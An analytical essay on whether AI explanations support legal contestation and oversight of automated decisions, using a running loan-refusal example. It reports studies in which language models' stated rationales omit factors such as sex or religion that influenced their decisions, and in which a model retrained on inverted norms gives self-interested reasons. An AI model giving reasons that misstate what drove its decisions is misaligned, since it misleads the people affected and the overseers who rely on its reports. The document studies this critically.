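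Roy and colleagues then examined 2,191 cases of attempted interference for new conflicts between the decision, the stated reasons and the résumé. They found such conflicts in all 93 cases where the interference reversed the decision, and in 8 of the 2,098 where it did not. The first result is not very surprising, because a model that shortlists someone who lacks a required qualification has to misstate the résumé, contradict its own assessment or rely on a permission that nobody gave. According to the paper's summary, decisions and justifications "often" diverge, but new conflicts appeared in fewer than 5% of these cases. The eight cases without a reversal are worrying because a reviewer who checked only the outcomes would have missed them.

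In their audit, Roy and colleagues define fidelity as consistency with the résumé, the screening rules and the permissions in force. They say explicitly that it does not establish whether an explanation represents the model's internal computation. Consistency is still useful, and a reviewer can check it from the file. If a manager waives a requirement, the record should show a waiver, not a qualification that the candidate lacks, or nobody could later tell an exception from an error. But consistency is a weaker test than faithfulness, and both letters about the debt-to-income ratio would pass it.

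### Rationales as testimony

*Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) argues that a rationale can be evidence even if the model produced it after the decision. The paper relies on Mark Bovens's definition of accountability as a relationship in which an actor explains and justifies its conduct to a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement. A forum such as a court judges the account it receives, because it can't observe the process behind the decision. An AI system is not a legal person, so the paper treats it as a "proxy actor". Auditors can read its rationales as testimony and trace them to the people who chose its training data and instructions.

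To show that a model's stated reasons can be traced to its training and instructions, one study trained three models on everyday social norms or on self-serving inversions of them, then gave them dilemmas about secrets and favouritism. Two researchers classified a sample of the rationales without knowing how each model had been trained. The original Llama model mostly cited safety rules or moral principles. After training on the inverted norms, it gave self-interested reasons in 85% of its sampled rationales. The shift was weaker in another model, Qwen. Instructions to be honest and fair eliminated self-interested reasons from the retrained Llama's rationales, and the opposite instructions produced them in 85% of the original Llama's.

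A model's stated reasons can therefore show how someone has configured it. If the lender's model began citing the lender's reputation as a reason for refusing loans, an auditor would have good reason to inspect its recent training and instructions. But the lender writes those instructions, so it has some control over this evidence. Nguyen and colleagues also found that the models trained on inverted norms scored highest for explicit, consistent justifications, and they warn that such justifications are harder to contest.

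A comparison with people strengthens the argument. Roy and colleagues cite field experiments that found discrimination by human recruiters in the United States and India, which employers are unlikely to admit in a rejection letter. Courts nevertheless accept officials' written reasons without examining the brain processes behind them. Requiring a model's reasons to match its internal computation would be a stricter standard than the law applies to people.

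Courts don't have to rely on an official's written reasons alone. They can call the official as a witness, ask about the file, compare the answers with those of colleagues, and punish lies. An official who may lose a job over a false statement has a motive to be careful, but a language model faces no such consequences. Anyone can question the model again, but *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same input can produce different outputs and different explanations from one run to the next. A court therefore can't tell whether an explanation is honest or true by checking whether the model repeats it.

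Experiments are a better way to find out why a model made a decision than asking it for reasons. An auditor can submit the same application a hundred times with and without the sentence about religion, which would not work with an official who remembered the first copy. The forum has to turn to the lender for the answerability that Bovens describes. A loan officer who studies the file, agrees with the model's reasons and signs them can testify about that judgement. An officer who signs them unread can be held responsible, but the signature is not evidence of why the model refused the application.

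### Legal uses that survive

Unverified reasons from a language model can't prove compliance with duties that depend on the actual grounds for a decision. US creditors must name the factors they actually considered, and the EU's highest court requires an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. A lender also can't answer a discrimination claim by pointing out that the model's reasons never mention sex or religion, because Arcuschin and colleagues found that both affected the decisions of models that rarely cited them.

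A model's stated reasons are better evidence against the organisation that uses them than in its favour. If the stated reasons for a refusal include religion, a regulator has reason to investigate, even though the model might have refused regardless of religion. A rationale that doesn't mention religion is weaker evidence that religion played no part.

When a lender sends an applicant a letter containing a language model's reasons for refusing a loan, the letter records what the applicant was told. Whatever caused the refusal, payslips can prove that an income figure in the letter is wrong, although correcting it might not reverse the decision. If a loan officer makes the decision instead, the officer can use the model's text as a draft and check its claims against the applicant's file.

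The lender has to rerun the model with altered applications to establish what the decision was actually based on. Three extra runs were enough for the two-condition rule because it always gives the same result for the same figures. A language model may give different results for the same application, so the lender would have to run each version many times, with the same model and instructions, and compare the refusal rates. If the model refused this applicant in 95 of 100 runs at €28,000 and in 20 of 100 at €30,000, the lender would have good evidence that income mattered, even if the letter didn't mention income.

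## Whether the recipient can use the explanation

Even if the lender goes back to its two-condition rule and keeps the reruns on file, so that its account of the refusal is true, the applicant may be unable to use that account. According to the third premise of the argument about evidence, an account that its recipient cannot use does not serve oversight, contestation or audit. Whether an account is usable depends on what the recipient has to decide. The applicant decides whether to object. The loan officer decides whether to overrule the model, as a caseworker does with a benefit claim or a clinician with a treatment. An auditor decides whether the whole system conforms to a standard.

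An explanation has audience fit if people make the decision in question better with it than without it. Researchers seldom check this. According to surveys cited in *The explanation dialogues*, they had evaluated only about a fifth of explanation methods with users at all. Asking people whether they found an explanation clear is easier, but Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) warn in *Understanding-First AI Engineering* that a clear and satisfying explanation can be false, and that confidence does not demonstrate understanding. In their view, how much a person needs to understand depends on who they are and what they want to do, but what is true does not.

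### One refusal, three readers

A lender might refuse an application after taking the applicant's income of €28,000 from last year's tax return, when the file also contains a more recent payslip. Each reader of the explanation would need a different selection of the facts about that refusal.

| Reader | Decision | What the explanation has to contain |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Whether to object | The two figures on file, the two minimums, and the fact that either shortfall was enough for a refusal |
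| Loan officer | Whether to overrule the model | The same, plus the source and age of each figure and what the model ignores, such as savings |
| Auditor | Whether the system conforms | The whole rule, the model version, the test results and the outcomes for all applicants |

An auditor would learn almost nothing from the applicant's version about how the lender treats other people. The auditor's version contains everything the applicant needs, but the applicant would have to find two figures in a technical file.

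Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*, looked at a similar range of readers in a hospital. The system they studied predicts how much longer each patient will stay in intensive care, and two of the researchers work for the company developing it. When the unit is full, a coordinator uses the predictions to help choose who can move to another ward. The developers worked with legal experts to compare what different readers want from an explanation with what the AI Act requires.

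Hummel and colleagues found that the Act places its duties mainly on the provider and the deployer, here the software company and the hospital. It contains little about the needs of the clinician who reads the prediction, apart from the requirement that people can oversee the system effectively. They also want the relationship between clinician and patient made explicit. The hospital could have complete instructions and the coordinator might still not know whether a prediction of two more days took account of yesterday's setback. Hummel and colleagues believe that explanation methods can fill part of this gap, but don't think they can deliver compliance alone, since that also requires risk management, technical standards and legal assessment.

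### Legal experts and a refused loan

The closest thing to a test of the loan example is *The explanation dialogues* itself. The researchers contacted about thirty specialists in data protection and automated decisions, of whom nine completed a questionnaire. They also held six interviews. The experts played the in-house legal adviser of a bank whose model refuses anyone with a risk score of 0.5 or more. Each of them saw a SHAP chart for the whole model and two of three local explanations:

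- a SHAP chart for the individual customer;
- a table of counterfactuals from a method called DiCE;
- a pair of if-then rules from a method called LORE, one for the refusal and one for the opposite result.

The experts did not agree that any of the four explanations complied with the GDPR. The global chart did worst. One expert would have needed training to read it, and another suspected that it gave the false impression that customers could improve their chances by moving money from a savings account to a current account. A small majority thought the counterfactuals were suitable for contesting the refusal, but most thought they were inadequate for checking whether the refusal was lawful and fair. The experts were evenly split on whether the local SHAP chart was suitable for contesting the refusal, and strongly negative about using it to check lawfulness. Only four people assessed the rules,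 and they disagreed about nearly everything.

The study gathered the views of very few people about an imaginary bank. It assumed that the explanations were faithful to the model and did not test this. Most of the complaints were about how well the explanations suited their audience and about their legal content. Specialists in the law on automated decisions struggled to read the charts, and an ordinary customer would hardly find them easier.

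Each expert also judged two refusals, one where the model had correctly rated the customer as high-risk and one where the rating was wrong. The experts wanted much the same information in both cases. That makes sense, since a refused customer doesn't know whether the rating was correct and needs the explanation to help them find out.

An expert's comment that customers "can contest the decision even if they do not understand the explanation" goes against the third premise. The comment is true, because customers don't have to show that they understand an explanation before asking for a review, and even a baffling chart might show them where to start asking questions. But they could have asked for the review without the chart. A lender that uses the chart as evidence that it enabled customers to contest refusals has to show that the chart helped.

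Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025), in *From Regulation to Interaction*, heard similar complaints about the AI Act. They approached 50 people working in law, policy and AI development, and interviewed the eight who agreed. Most thought that explanations have to vary with the reader and the field, and one called tools like SHAP "too technical for most end-users". Several feared that vague rules would lead companies to adopt superficial explanations just to meet the formal requirement. The paper describes only one of the eight as a legal expert, so the interviews are better evidence of what practitioners worry about than of what the Act requires. Two interviewees assumed that readable models are less accurate, which Rudin disputes for much of the data that lenders use.

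### When an expert disagrees with the explanation

A recipient may find an explanation unconvincing because it is a bad explanation or because it is a good explanation of a bad decision. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) provide an example in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*. They trained a language model to predict from the text of a case whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation. They then used two extraction methods to pick out the passages on which the prediction supposedly depended.

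One legal expert read the facts of ten cases about the right to a fair trial or to private and family life, knowing that the court had found a violation, and marked the passages that supported this. A second expert assessed all three selections for each case, thirty documents, and judged whether the marked passages supported a violation and whether they were enough to conclude that there was one. Four legal experts had first worked through twelve other decisions to agree on what "support" meant.

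The extraction methods scored well on comprehensiveness, which tests the model with the selected passages removed, and sufficiency, which tests it with only those passages kept. But the passages differed substantially from the reasons that the legal experts accepted. A model can apparently predict violations from features of the text that a lawyer would not treat as legal grounds.

Such passages would be of little use to a judge who needs reasons for a ruling, but they could be very useful to a judge deciding whether to trust the prediction, because a prediction that depends on legally irrelevant passages deserves little weight. A litigant might also quote them in an appeal. Replacing them with passages the experts preferred would make the explanation more persuasive, but it would hide the prediction's reliance on irrelevant material. Expert approval is therefore a poor measure of whether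 an explanation suits readers who need to find mistakes.

### Do explanations help people catch errors?

The loan officer oversees the system, and Article 14 of the AI Act requires the system's design to help overseers resist over-reliance, which means accepting the system's output when it is wrong. An explanation can increase over-reliance even while making the officer's decisions more accurate on average.

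Suppose the model is right about 80 of 100 applications. Without explanations, the officer accepts 70 of the 80 right outputs and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. With explanations, the officer accepts 78 of the right outputs and 16 of the wrong ones.

| | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs overruled | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 70 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 80 |
| With explanations | 78 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 82 |

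The law requires an officer in order to catch errors, but the officer now catches 4 instead of 10. The lender could still truthfully report that explanations improved decisions.

Experiments have found this pattern. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people classify reviews and answer questions from a law-school admission test with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their performance. Adding explanations didn't improve it further, but made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was correct. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see the inputs and weights of a simple model were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing when it made a large mistake.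 The researchers suspected that the extra information overloaded participants.

Explanations can also work as the law intends. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with suggestions from an AI. When a maze was hard and the explanation made the suggestion much easier to check, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions. In easy mazes the explanations made little difference. They suggest that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, so an explanation helps if it lowers the effort. If the loan officer sees "income €28,000, from last year's tax return; newer payslip on file", they can open the payslip in seconds, whereas a SHAP value of −0.5 doesn't point them to any document they could check.

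The content of the explanation may matter as well. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) had 48 people recruited online decide whether to grant parole. Each participant made decisions without help, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus an explanation based on a formal definition of fairness. The study varied the order of these conditions to separate the effect of the explanations from that of practice. The explanations made decisions fairer, as the title reports. However, the participants were not parole officials, and fairer results across a group don't establish that anyone spotted the wrong recommendation in a particular case. The title of *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) suggests that explanations may even win support for models that don't deserve it.

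Studies that measure only people's impressions can't distinguish between these outcomes. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), people rated both their understanding and their trust in the AI significantly higher when explanation charts came with text written by a language model than when they didn't. They may have understood more, but the ratings would also have risen if the text was fluent and wrong, and the previous section's experiments give some reason to worry about that. A lender wanting evidence of oversight could add applications with known errors to the officer's queue and count how many the officer caught with each kind of explanation.

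### Explanations that discourage appeals

For the affected person, the equivalent of over-reliance is accepting a decision they should have challenged. ResponseSource's press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (10 November 2026) describes a relevant experiment. Researchers from University College Dublin's business school and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 adults in the UK to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. They told one group how the AI worked (a process explanation), told another how it had reached its recommendation (an outcome explanation), and gave a third no explanation.

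Explanations raised people's confidence that the process was reliable from 2.82 to 4.22 on a seven-point scale, and their emotional trust in it from 2.72 to 3.60. They also made people less inclined to appeal:

| Explanation | Intention to appeal (seven-point scale) |
|---|---|
| None | 5.26 |
| Process | 4.46 |
| Outcome | 4.33 |

The press release presents this as good news for courts, and it may be. Appeals cost money and prolong disputes, so a litigant with a hopeless case is better off not appealing. The researchers attribute the gain in trust to a sense that the procedure was fair. Feeling respected was the strongest factor and accounted for 61–72% of the relationship between explanations and trust.

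But fewer appeals are a good thing only if the rulings were right. An explanation that serves contestation should discourage appeals against sound rulings and encourage appeals against flawed ones. An average across people who imagined losing can't show whether that happened. The process explanation is the more troubling of the two. It describes how the AI works in general and contains nothing about the litigant's own case, so it can hardly have shown anyone that the ruling against them was correct. Yet it lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, almost as much as the outcome explanation, which lowered it by 0.93.

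According to *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025), general information about a system, such as how developers tested it and how often it errs, might help a litigant argue that the court should not have used it at all. To challenge how the system reached a conclusion about them, the litigant needs an explanation of that specific conclusion, and even this can mislead them if it is unfaithful.

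How much this matters depends on what contestation is for. Metikoš and van Domselaar compare four answers:

- On a law-and-economics view, procedures should minimise the combined cost of wrong rulings and of the proceedings themselves. An explanation is worth providing only if it prevents enough errors to pay for itself, and a cheap, opaque system could be acceptable even if it sometimes errs in small cases.
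- Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher, held that litigants have a moral right to a correct decision, whatever society gains from a wrong one. On that view, an explanation has to help them find the error.
- A dignitarian view values taking part in the argument for its own sake. Reasons that a litigant can debate may then suffice, even if they only approximate what the system did.
- A relational view asks how an institution treats people, including whether they have a voice and whether the court meets them as equals.

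The Dublin result looks most favourable on the relational view, since respect accounted for most of the effect. Psychologists have long found that people care about fair treatment whether or not they win, partly because they take it as a sign of whether others value them as members of society. Metikoš and van Domselaar lean towards the relational view, but they do so because they think it takes account of whether litigants can use their rights in practice. An explanation that leaves people feeling respected but with nothing to argue does not help them do that. They also report that critics of the dignitarian view warn that explanations can lend legitimacy to systems that keep making mistakes. For instance, a court could describe a profiling system as unbiased even though the system singled out ethnic minorities.

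A hearing might be a better way to give people a voice. In earlier experiments, reported in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that people considered AI judges less fair than human ones, and that both a hearing and an interpretable ruling narrowed the gap. At a hearing, a litigant can at least tell the court that a fact is wrong, whereas reading an explanation only prepares them to do so. People may also mistake clarity for fairness. Participants in the *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) frequently judged decisions fair when they could understand them, and a clear explanation of an unlawful rule would tend to make that rule seem fair too.

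All of this evidence comes from imagined cases. People who have actually lost in court face deadlines and legal bills, and some have a lawyer who will read the explanation for them. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of how researchers have evaluated AI in the justice system, found no study of the effects on people whose own cases had gone through an AI-assisted process in the UK. The size of the Dublin effect outside the laboratory is therefore unknown. Within the laboratory, explanations weakened the wish to appeal but did not remove it, since the average participant who received one still scored slightly above the middle of the scale.

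The EU's highest court has held that the explanation due under the GDPR is mainly meant to help people express a view on a decision and contest it. A process explanation like the one in the experiment does little for that purpose. An outcome explanation can serve it if it names grounds that the person can check. A fall in complaints does not show that either kind of explanation serves this purpose. If our lender began sending friendlier letters and received half as many objections, the letters might have reassured people it had rightly refused, or pacified people whose income it had recorded incorrectly. The lender could find out by comparing how often people objected when the data on file were correct and when they were not.

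### Short explanations and complete ones

Shortening an explanation to make it clearer leaves out more of what the system did. One of the lawyers interviewed for *The explanation dialogues* described a trade-off between how accurate an explanation is and how easy it is to understand. Some of the experts wanted more information, while others wanted less, in plainer words.

The conflict doesn't arise in every case. Leaving something out doesn't make the remaining statements false, and a simple rule may fit on one line. An omission becomes a problem when it changes what the reader does. Zhu and colleagues say that a useful simplification preserves the relationships that matter for its intended use. One way to apply this is to ask whether the reader would make the same decision after reading the full record.

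The letter "We refused you because your income was below our minimum" is true and simple, but it fails this test for the same reason that the income anchor failed as advice. An applicant who really earns €31,000 would send payslips and expect a loan, unaware of the second shortfall. The letter would pass if it added "and you have been in your job for less than two years".

Several experts in *The explanation dialogues* suggested ways to avoid choosing between a short explanation and a complete one. Some would combine charts with plain text, or a global explanation with a local one. One proposed giving a brief answer first, with more detail for anyone who clicks on it. Zhu and colleagues propose a similar approach, "shared evidence with audience-specific views", for organisations with many kinds of readers. The lender would keep one record of the refusal and derive the applicant's letter,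 the officer's screen and the auditor's file from it. They illustrate the approach with hypothetical cases and don't claim to have shown that it works in practice.

Layered explanations differ from simply telling different people different things because they draw on a common record. If the letter to the applicant mentions only income while the auditor's file shows that job tenure also counted, anyone with both documents can see the discrepancy. Explanations produced by separate methods cannot be checked this way, because a SHAP chart and a counterfactual can differ without either being wrong. But any fault in the record carries over to every layer, so if the lender derived the record from an unfaithful stand-in for the model, the letter, the screen and the file will all be wrong even though they agree.

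Layers also give the lender some control over what people find out, since many will read only the first one. One interviewee mentioned "consumer fatigue", and others mentioned the needs of people who require a translation or have a disability. For someone who can't use the link, the first layer is the whole explanation, so it should contain what they need to decide whether to object. In the running example, that includes the €28,000, because "Your income was below our minimum" would not reveal that the lender had the wrong figure.

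If a scorecard has 40 items, the first page cannot hold every figure. The lender might name the four items that lowered the applicant's score the most and link to a list of the other 36, with the data on file for each, in case one of those contains a mistake.

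## Whether an explanation shows that a decision was wrong or unlawful

Even if the refusal letter is accurate and the applicant understands it, the letter doesn't show whether the lender should have refused. According to the fourth premise of the argument about evidence, an explanation also needs a legal link to the facts on which a right depends. For someone contesting a decision, those facts are the ones that show it was mistaken or unlawful. The two are separate, since a careful lender may lawfully refuse someone who would have repaid, and a lender that predicts repayment perfectly may still break discrimination law.

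### Four levels of error

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) work out what an applicant would have to show to prove that a loan refusal was a mistake. An applicant who seeks recourse accepts that they are a bad risk today, whereas one who contests the refusal believes that they would repay the loan in their present circumstances.

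Freiesleben and colleagues hold the lender to its own standards. It wants to lend to people who will repay, but it can't know in advance who they are. So it sets a threshold τ, say 80%, and means to lend to anyone whose chance of repaying is higher. The two minimums are its way of estimating that chance. Three decisions can then differ:

d\* = approve if the applicant would in fact repay

d(x) = approve if P(repay | x) > τ, where x is the applicant's true income and time in the job

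d̂(x̃) = approve if the model's estimate for x̃, the figures on file, is above τ

The lender acts on d̂(x̃), which can differ from d(x) because the model is wrong about people like the applicant or because the file is wrong. Even if the model and the file are both right, the applicant may be an exception who would have repaid despite a poor record, and then d(x) differs from d\*.

The table runs from the strongest ground for reversing a refusal to the weakest.

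| Level | What the applicant can show | Evidence that may establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | They would have repaid | Facts about them that the model did not consider |
| Epistemic contestability | Their true details warranted a loan by the lender's own threshold | Wrong data on file, or disagreement among equally good models |
| "Somewhere contestability" | The model decides wrongly about someone with similar details | A counterfactual or anchor that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |
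| "Somewhere inaccuracy" | The model's estimate is off for someone with similar details | A LIME chart that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |

"Normative" here refers to the lender's own aim, not to morality or law. Only the top two levels concern the applicant's own case, and Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the common explanation methods never reach either level.

### Why counterfactuals, LIME and anchors fall short

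Many scholars have hoped that people could find mistakes by comparing explanations with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues give an example from German credit records. A decision tree refused someone who had asked for a loan of 1,344, and the nearest counterfactual that would have led to approval was asking for 38 more. There is no obvious reason for a slightly larger loan to be safer, so the model seems to have made a mistake. But the mistake could be the approval at 1,382 rather than the refusal at 1,344.

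Their first theorem generalizes this. Suppose the applicant and the counterfactual person are less than ε apart and so similar that they should get the same decision. Then the model decides wrongly about someone within ε of the applicant. Because the model decided differently about them, one of its decisions must be wrong, though the proof doesn't identify which.

A counterexample shows that the applicant's own refusal can be correct. In it, a lender knows one number x, between 0 and 1, about each applicant and lends if the chance of repayment is above 0.5. The true chance is x, but the model estimates it as 2x when x is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x otherwise.

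| | True chance | Model's estimate | Right decision | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant, x = 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Counterfactual, x = 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.52 | Refuse | Approve |

Even if the lender would have approved someone almost identical to the applicant, the correct decision may have been to refuse them both.

LIME can reveal even less about whether a decision was wrong. For an applicant at x = 0.6, the model's estimate of the chance of repayment falls as x rises, although the true chance rises. A LIME chart would show this error accurately. But the model correctly approves everyone between 0.5 and 0.7, so neither this applicant nor anyone with a similar x has received a wrong decision.

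For anchors, the common-sense rule names a sufficient reason, such as "Anyone with ten years in the same job and an income of €25,000 should get this loan." The anchor "If income is below €30,000, the application fails" conflicts with this rule, so if the rule is sound, the model is wrong about such people. The rule does not cover the refused applicant, who has one year in the job. The result is less damaging to anchors than it looks, because it depends on the rule not covering the person who complains. If a sound rule did cover the applicant, the refusal would be wrong, but the applicant could then prove the mistake from the rule and the refusal, without the anchor.

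All of this relies on common sense, which is often wrong. A lender may treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently because only the 18-year-old can sign a binding contract. Very high incomes sometimes come from irregular self-employment, so even the rule that a higher income means lower risk has exceptions.

Some of these explanations would be sufficient under a weaker standard of proof. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes information sufficient to trigger a review from information sufficient to overturn the decision. It defines contestability by the lower standard, a serious possibility of error. The counterfactual about borrowing 38 more would probably meet it. But for a solely automated decision in the EU, the applicant can ask for human intervention without giving evidence. The explanation is then useful mainly for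 showing the reviewer where to look, and most models make errors somewhere.

### Disagreement among equally good models

The lender might have trained its model on past loans instead of writing down two minimums. Training involves choices that no evidence can settle, such as the random numbers it starts from. Different choices can produce models that predict repayment equally well overall but give different predictions for particular applicants. This is called predictive multiplicity. Freiesleben and colleagues count models as equally good only if they come from the same selection process, so that they also share the developers' assumptions about lending.

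Suppose the lender has no good reason to prefer the model it happened to get. If the applicant's details on file are correct, then

P(the model decides wrongly) ≥ min{ P(the model approves), P(the model refuses) }

where the probabilities run over all the models that the process could have produced. To see why, consider the two possibilities. If the applicant's details warrant a loan, every model that refuses is wrong. If they warrant a refusal, every model that approves is wrong. Either way, the share of wrong models is at least the smaller of the two shares. Suppose the lender trains 100 such models and 38 approve the applicant. The estimated lower bound on the chance of error is min(0.38, 0.62) = 0.38.

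That figure casts some doubt on a lender's claim that its refusal was well founded, but it is an average over possible models, not the chance that this refusal was wrong. It also does not show which decision is right. If 62 models had approved the applicant and 38 had refused, the bound would still be 0.38, although the refusal would look far more doubtful. An applicant should therefore ask how many models approved and how many refused. If all 100 models refused, the estimate would be zero, but they all learned from the same records and could share the same mistake.

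Freiesleben and colleagues treat multiplicity as a ground for reversing a decision, but it seems a better ground for reviewing the decision more closely. If 38 models with the opposite result were enough to reverse a refusal, 38 would also be enough to reverse an approval, and the lender could not offer anyone a stable decision. The spread of the models' estimates can help a loan officer judge what to do. If they all lie between 78% and 82%, the applicant is a borderline case. If they range from 40% to 95%, the models have learned little about people like the applicant, and the officer has more reason to seek other information.

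They recommend that lenders tell each applicant how far the models disagree. The lender should draw the models at random and without regard to the applicant's details, since it could otherwise choose models that agree with the refusal.

### Wrong entries in the file

Mistakes in the data give an applicant a more direct argument. Suppose the applicant really earns €31,000 and has been in the job for three years. The lender can run the model on both the original file and the corrected one.

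| Entries corrected | Income | Years in job | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €28,000 | 1 | Refuse |
| Job tenure only | €28,000 | 3 | Refuse |
| Income only | €31,000 | 1 | Refuse |
| Both | €31,000 | 3 | Approve |

An applicant who noticed only the wrong job tenure could prove that the file was inaccurate, but the refusal would still stand. Correcting both entries reverses it. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that such a refusal is epistemically contestable if the applicant can establish the true details, the model would reach a different decision with those details, and the model is correct. The lender is in no position to deny that the model is correct, because it relies on the same model to refuse other applicants.

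Applicants often can't see the entries that matter. A lender may have taken a court judgment from the record of someone with the same name, or counted one debt twice. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want applicants to receive the data used about them and to be able to run the model on a limited number of other inputs ("what-if" access).

An ordinary counterfactual might reveal the error in this example, because it would name €30,000 and two years, and the applicant would know that they met both. But if the scorecard had 40 items, the counterfactual would probably name only two or three, and the wrong entry could be any of the others. For a similar reason, Huang and Grote call counterfactuals an inefficient way to detect errors in data. They too propose letting people test counterfactuals they choose themselves, up to a limit.

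### Facts that the model never considered

A decision can follow correctly from everything on file and still be wrong about the person. A student flagged by cheating-detection software might produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts. A loan applicant might produce a signed contract for a better-paid job that starts next month. Freiesleben and colleagues use the term "overruling evidence" for further facts that would change the correct decision if added to those the model used. They appeal to the principle of total evidence, set out by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap in 1947, that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence available.

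They also offer a theorem that considering more facts does not, on average, lead a decision-maker to make more wrong decisions, provided it estimates the chances perfectly both with and without the added facts. The proof works for a threshold of 50% but not for thresholds in general. Suppose the lender with a threshold of 80% knows only that 85% of applicants repay. It approves everyone and is wrong about 15% of them. A new fact then divides the applicants into two equal groups, of whom 95% and 75% repay. The lender approves the first group and refuses the second. It is wrong about 5% of the people it approves and 75% of the people it refuses, which is 40% of all applicants.

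The lender's 80% threshold makes sense if a default costs it four times as much as turning away a good customer. With those costs, its average loss per applicant falls from 0.15 × 4 = 0.60 to ½(0.05 × 4) + ½(0.75 × 1) = 0.475 when it considers more evidence. Considering more evidence therefore serves the lender's own aims, as the argument requires, but it does not guarantee that the lender will refuse fewer people who would have repaid.

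In practice, the lender's model has no input for a signed job contract, so the applicant has to argue how much the contract improves the odds of repayment, and the two sides often end up negotiating. Nobody could foresee some mistakes, such as refusing a person with a hopeless record who later wins the lottery and would have repaid. Freiesleben and colleagues think decision-makers should be most willing to hear further evidence when their model predicts poorly or the particular case is uncertain.

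### Whether applicants have a right to this evidence

According to Freiesleben and colleagues, the GDPR arguably gives people these kinds of evidence already. Article 22(3) lets them express their point of view, which could include submitting new facts. "Explanation", read broadly, could include what-if access and a report on multiplicity. Under Recital 71, organisations should use appropriate statistical procedures, correct inaccurate data and minimise errors.

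This reading is strongest for the data on file and for new facts, where it stays close to the text, and weakest for multiplicity. The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", and the lender applied one model, not 100. Germany's Federal Court of Justice has since held that the GDPR gives people no right to learn how scientifically sound a scoring model is, and telling them how many models would have decided differently comes close to telling them that.

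Lenders could also object to the cost. Each additional model would have to meet the same standards of fairness and accountability as the one in use, and staff would have to read whatever applicants sent in. The additional models would cost less than it might seem, because a lender can train them once and use them for every applicant, but reading new evidence would take staff time in each case.

Secrecy is a more serious problem for what-if access. If the minimum income is between €28,000 and €40,000 for someone with ten years in the job, an applicant could find it to the nearest euro in 14 attempts by halving the range each time. The four runs in the table above reveal much less. Limiting the number of attempts, or allowing applicants to test only values they can document, would protect most of the model.

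Freiesleben and colleagues answer that without such evidence the right to contest is effectively meaningless, and that an organisation unable to provide it should perhaps not automate the decision. Their argument is convincing for the data on file, which the organisation can send with almost no effort. They concede that their account suits situations where both sides want accurate decisions. They do not say who should supply the evidence when the organisation would rather hide its mistakes.

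*Beyond Explanation*, a survey of 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions, offers some support for looking at more than the explanation. It sorts the resolved cases by how well the organisation had explained its decision and by whether the challengers had obtained evidence such as inputs, outputs or comparable cases. Challengers with evidence won 94% of the time, whether they had a detailed explanation or none. All four challengers who had a detailed explanation but no such evidence lost. The paper acknowledges that these figures can't establish that evidence wins cases, because challengers with strong cases are more likely both to obtain evidence and to win. A single researcher classified the cases, and the number resolved without evidence is 11 in one table and 13 in another.

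### The case for justification instead of explanation

The four levels measure a refusal against the lender's own standards, so a refusal that follows those standards does not count as a mistake, even if the standards are unlawful. Someone who complains that the two-year rule disadvantages women returning to work after having children is asking what entitles the lender to have the rule, not claiming that the lender misapplied it.

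Górski argues that technical explanations don't address whether a decision was wrong or unlawful. Developers created explanation methods for their own needs, such as finding bugs, while consumers need knowledge that helps them protect their interests. When a lender passes the output of such a method on to a customer, Górski calls the result a "regulatory fiction", because the lender formally complies with a transparency rule but its compliance has no real effect.

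The argument relies on a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how someone arrived at a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is the reasons that support it. A judge who follows an expert's opinion must give reasons for the judgment and can't merely report that the expert decided the case. Górski thinks a bank that follows a credit score should also have to give reasons for its decision.

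A justification, in this view, sets out the facts, the relevant provisions of law and contract, and an argument that connects them. European guidelines on automated decisions point in this direction by asking organisations to say why they consider each category of data pertinent. The Consumer Credit Directive supplies a standard to argue from, since it requires lenders to use relevant and accurate information that is necessary and proportionate to the loan. The letter to the applicant might then read:

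"We have to assess whether you can repay. Our records show an income of €28,000, which would leave too little for the instalments after ordinary living costs. We also consider how long you have been in your job, because customers with less than two years in a job have missed payments more often."

The applicant can dispute the income figure, the estimate of living costs, or the claim about missed payments. If the explanation said only "Income and time in job each lowered your result by 0.5", the applicant would have none of these details to dispute.

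*An Uninterpretable Right* (Engelfriet, 2025) traces the problem to a mismatch between legal and machine reasoning. Legal explanations presuppose causes that people can understand and norms that justify the outcome. Most modern machine-learning systems can't meaningfully provide either, because they infer from statistical patterns. Counterfactuals do not turn those patterns into legitimate grounds. The paper proposes a four-part test, the "legitimacy bridge", that ties transparency to justification. It accepts that explanations may help auditors, but not that they can be the legal foundation of accountability. *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Kolarova and Schmude, 2025) likewise argues that people want to know why an outcome is "right", which a description of the system does not tell them.

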